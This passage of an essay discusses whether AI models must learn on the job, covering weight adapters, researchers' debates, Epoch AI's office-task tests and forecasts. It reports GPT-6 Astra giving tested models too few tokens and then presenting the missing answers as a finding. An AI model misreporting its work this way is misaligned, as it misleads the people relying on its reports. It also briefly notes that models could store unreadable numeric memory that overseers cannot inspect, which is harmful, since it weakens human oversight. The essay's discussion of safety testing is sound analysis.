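A fourth test used chains of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's success rate from zero to 40.0%, but the smaller model was trained on a stronger model's successful work rather than its own experience. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

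For the editing firm, taking on a new client resembles learning a new field, while an existing client starting to state rents in full is a change to a single fact. The two cases might therefore need different kinds of weight update. If the firm used notes instead, it would add a page for the new client and correct a line for the existing one.

### The cost of personal weights

A rank-32 adapter like the one Mirtaheri and colleagues trained holds 1.6% as many numbers as a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, twice the share of a rank-16 adapter. The tables in the 70-billion-weight example model are larger, so the share is only about 0.6%. The whole adapter for that model takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, a quarter of the cache the model needs for a single report with its remarks, so storing one adapter per customer is practical.

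Training costs more than using context. An agent that learns through context can keep a record of the one attempt it makes for a customer, while GRPO has to compare a group of attempts, and somebody has to pay for the extra ones. GRPO also needs a reward for each attempt. Programming tasks often come with tests that can supply it, but an edited report has no such test, and the senior editor won't grade 16 versions.

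Serving the adapters is also awkward. A server is efficient because it passes many customers' tokens through the same weights together. With personal adapters, it also has to fetch each customer's extra tables and apply them only to that customer's tokens. *Cartridges* notes that this requires special software, whereas servers already manage a separate cache for each user. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. When the provider releases a better model, the firm has to train a new adapter from its saved reports, but it can use a notes file with the new model straight away.

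Researchers have nevertheless built systems that learn this way during use. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe two from 2026. CLaaS (continual learning as a service), by Fallah and colleagues, updates a deployed agent's weights from its experience. ASCENT, by Lu and Gong, trains agents by self-distillation as they work through a series of tasks. In Fallah and colleagues' own comparison, weight updates did better than context on instructions designed to be hard to follow.

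## Whether AI needs to learn on the job to do people's work

Updating a model's weights while it works is expensive and awkward, and the editing firm may not need to do it. A model could replace an employee by being good enough from the first day, or by keeping notes. Researchers disagree about how much of people's work a model can do without such updates.

### Patel's podcast editors

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to help produce a podcast. The models rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and co-wrote essays, and Patel rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what the audience liked and thinking about how to improve, but the models didn't get better. Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less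 because of their raw intelligence.

He compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next student. No notes, however good, will be enough for the next student to play well.

Patel saw models learn within a session. After he had rewritten about four of a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good, but the next session started from nothing. Compacting the session into a summary didn't solve this, because Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement when the summary left out the reason for it. So his complaint is mostly about keeping what was learned, the second claimed human advantage.

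Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI companies pay for practice environments to teach models skills in advance, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, while people don't rehearse every program they might need. One defence of this approach is that a company trains a skill once and every customer benefits. A $1 million environment for a spreadsheet program with a million users would cost a dollar per user.

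But much of a job is specific to one workplace. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to tell whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. A new employee can learn the difference from an explanation, but Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

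### Weaknesses other than learning

In a comment on the June essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought that people and models differ only in degree. Greenblatt argued that people at work notice when something went well or badly, either from a colleague's remark or by looking at the result, and then adjust, and that reinforcement learning works the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks, and they learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt expects both to improve. Greenblatt also thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's transcript problem already if providers had made it easy to do.

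Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, they couldn't match a programmer given three hours for a job, usually because they got confused or were bad at working through many steps. A programmer learns too little in three hours for that to explain the difference.

A rough calculation supports his view that AI will do much of people's work before it learns as efficiently as they do. Greenblatt puts the computation a brain does in a lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, and in 2025 he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon:

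10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model could learn as much as a person from each experience, using the same amount of computation, one training run would give it 3,300 lifetimes of learning, and it would almost immediately become far more capable than any person. So either models will continue to need more data than people, or they will need much more computation per experience to learn as people do. Greenblatt expects companies to compensate with more data and computation, and to automate AI research before models match the best human learners.

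### Broad training and long contexts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that the difference in learning matters much. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he accepts that models train on trillions of tokens and people don't, and calls this a real puzzle. But he places a model's training somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, because people are born with a structured brain and models start from random weights. On this view, learning in the context window falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He says that trained models are very good at adapting within a context of a million tokens.

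Patel asked why companies bother to teach models particular office programs if models can learn so well from context. Amodei replied that the aim isn't to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained mostly on fiction and didn't do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, though not very accurately. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies move from mathematics contests to a wider range of tasks.

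Patel and Amodei also disagree about why AI is spreading slowly through companies. Patel thinks the models are missing something, because one that could do the work would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes. Amodei blames legal reviews, security permissions and old software, and points out that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in 2025. Both have a point. Customers clearly pay for models that don't learn on the job, but $10 billion is 1/5,000 of the $50 trillion that Patel says employers pay people each year.

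This view is convenient for Amodei, who runs a company that sells models with frozen weights, but others share it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that simply making systems larger will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it".

### A world too large to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed argue the opposite in Sequoia Capital's podcast. The world contains many other minds, so it is far more complex than any one mind, and every learner can only roughly approximate it. The best approximation depends on the part of the world the learner is in, so a learner that moves into a new part, or whose surroundings change, must keep learning. Sutton says that he cares what the interviewers are thinking, and that nobody could generate training data about that. Likewise, no provider could have trained a model on the property manager's preferences before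 the manager expressed them.

Javed's main example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. Their brains adapt after something they had relied on for decades stops being true.

One interviewer objected that companies train self-driving cars largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers keep finding and correcting differences between the simulation and the road, so the people do the continual learning. The same is true of language models to some extent. A provider learns from experience, even though its models don't, when it finds out what its last model did badly and releases a better one a few months later.

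This argument is good support for the claim that something has to keep adapting, but weaker support for the claim that it has to be the weights. If the property manager starts stating rents in full, the firm can change a line in the notes. Javed accepts that context can hold part of what a model learns, but thinks the weights must change too. The example of walking supports this for bodily skills, which are hard to write down, but it is weaker evidence for cases like the rents.

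### Famous theorems and ordinary office tasks

Sutton also finds it strange to say that a system that no longer learns has PhD-level expertise. In mathematics, though, models with frozen weights have gone well beyond that level. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) mentions hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to find.

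A mathematical problem suits such a model unusually well. The problem statement contains all the criteria for success, and most of the useful background is published. The model can check whether a proof is correct without asking anyone. If it learns something from a failed attempt, it needs to remember it only until it finishes the proof.

Epoch AI tested models on office tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria it uses for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. An employee who had handed in any of this work would have had to revise or redo it.

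*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on an index that combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Some of the failures look like failures to learn. When Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of the house style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read, while one of Epoch AI's designers produced a clean, simple one. Other failures fit Greenblatt's view better. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.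 An experienced researcher would see this mistake without first spending a month at Epoch AI.

Hong also found that the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't tell good work from bad also can't reliably learn from its own results.

The study can't show how much on-the-job learning would help, because Epoch AI's employees have had months or years of feedback from their colleagues and the models didn't get a comparable trial period. The result that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch AI kept. Before the October results, it had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work, so AI already does some of this small piece of office work without learning on the job.

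### Patel's change of forecast

In November 2026, Patel said he expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

The progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at, because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. Much of the work is trying many ideas and connecting results from neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that models can prove theorems but show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work.

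He also cites evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company makes progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as it did a year ago, and that using AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

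Patel still holds the same view of what current models lack. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". But he has changed his mind about whether automated AI researchers could fix this. In December 2025, he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to learn efficiently. He now expects narrow progress in AI research to produce generally capable systems within about a year.

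Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, objects that somebody has to define what to measure, and that models will find ways to score well without improving. Patel suggests measures such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on such a test, ARC-AGI-3, and still failed all of Epoch AI's office tasks. A good score for learning small games doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a job, so Wu's objection is still serious.

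### What copies can do that people cannot

Even if models never learn as efficiently as people, they can partly compensate because one expensive round of training serves every copy. If copies also learned at work, they could pool what they learned. Patel describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge in which many agents would do different jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would learn from all of them by distillation. The next agents would start from that updated model. Patel thinks such a system might become superintelligent without any better algorithms, because one model would in effect be learning every job in the world.

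Pooling would help most with rare events. Suppose a problem comes up with one client in a thousand. Someone who works for 100 clients in a career has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of ever seeing it. If a thousand agents work for one client each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 63%, and the others can learn from that one.

But each added agent helps less as the number grows. With two thousand agents, the chance is 86%, so the second thousand add only 23 percentage points. Patel expects such diminishing returns, and doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the others had missed. For this reason, and because rivals copy each other's methods quickly, he doesn't expect the first company with a learning model to leave all the others behind.

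A limited form of pooling already exists. In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Javed says that Cursor, which makes programming tools, gathers data from many users and updates its model on all of it together. The variety protects the model from catastrophic forgetting, which it would risk if it trained on one user's example at a time. But Javed wants to teach a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn. Pooling could make a model a better editor in general, but it wouldn't teach the model what one property manager means by "unit". That client also may not want its competitors' editors to benefit from its reports.

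### Testing a model that keeps changing

The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing strictly separate. According to Transformer, Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

Suppose a provider had 10,000 business customers, each with a model that updated its weights every night. After a year, the provider would have released 3.65 million versions but tested only the first. Some later versions might have lost part of their safety training, since further training can weaken it even when the new data are harmless. Others might have gained abilities that the first version didn't have. A coding assistant, for example, might learn to break into systems while helping a security researcher.

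A provider could rerun a short set of tests after each update and go back to the previous version if any test fails. This would catch only the problems the provider had thought to test for. Pooled learning would make testing easier, because all the customers would share the same version and the provider would have one new version to test each night instead of 10,000.

Notes also change how a model behaves, so freezing the weights doesn't remove the problem. But people can read notes and delete a line that tells a model to skip a safety check, while nobody can read a change to millions of weights in the same way. Greenblatt sees a similar danger in one possible way of improving memory, which is to have a model leave itself lists of numbers instead of words. He thinks this would greatly increase the risk of AI pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend.

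Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that models with several learning systems running in parallel can become "really hard to control", because nobody knows which part is making the mistakes. Lambert worries about the companies, and would rather not offer the public a chatbot that learns constantly from its users, as social media feeds already do, while companies profit from holding people's attention. Amodei has suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be a way to keep them safe.

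### How soon it could happen

Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job as people do have differed by many years, as have broader forecasts of AI progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes two more forecasts, from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any office job as easily and quickly as a person |
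| A writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, in reply | June 2025 | Even odds of such learning by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, according to Transformer | By early 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
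| Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of the same, with full automation most likely around 2040 |

The best reason to expect AI to learn on the job soon is that AI may do the research. The *AI 2027* writer argued in 2025 that once AI can write software better than any person, ideas that would otherwise have arrived in 2032 will arrive that same year. The first version might also be crude, with providers fine-tuning a model on data from its work every week, and later every day, much as Cursor already does with its users' data. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed.

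On the other side, Bing Liu points out that people still prepare the data that models learn from. To learn like a person, a model would have to collect its own data from whatever happens to it and work out what problem it is trying to solve, without overwriting what it already knows. Javed thinks the methods he and Sutton favour, which include continual backpropagation, can't simply be added to an existing model. A developer would have to train a new one from scratch so that it learned how to learn during training. Companies may also have easier ways to improve their products. Greenblatt gave this in 2025 as the reason so few had tried to update models during use.

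Patel predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would improve gradually, without a single breakthrough, as learning from context has since GPT-3 showed in 2020 that it could work. He expected an early version in 2026 that would fall well short of human ability. This has proved roughly right. Some models now get better at a long board game by keeping notes, and researchers have built systems that update their weights during use, but the leading models still normally work with frozen weights. Douglas's forecast has not yet come true, and its deadline is only a few weeks away.
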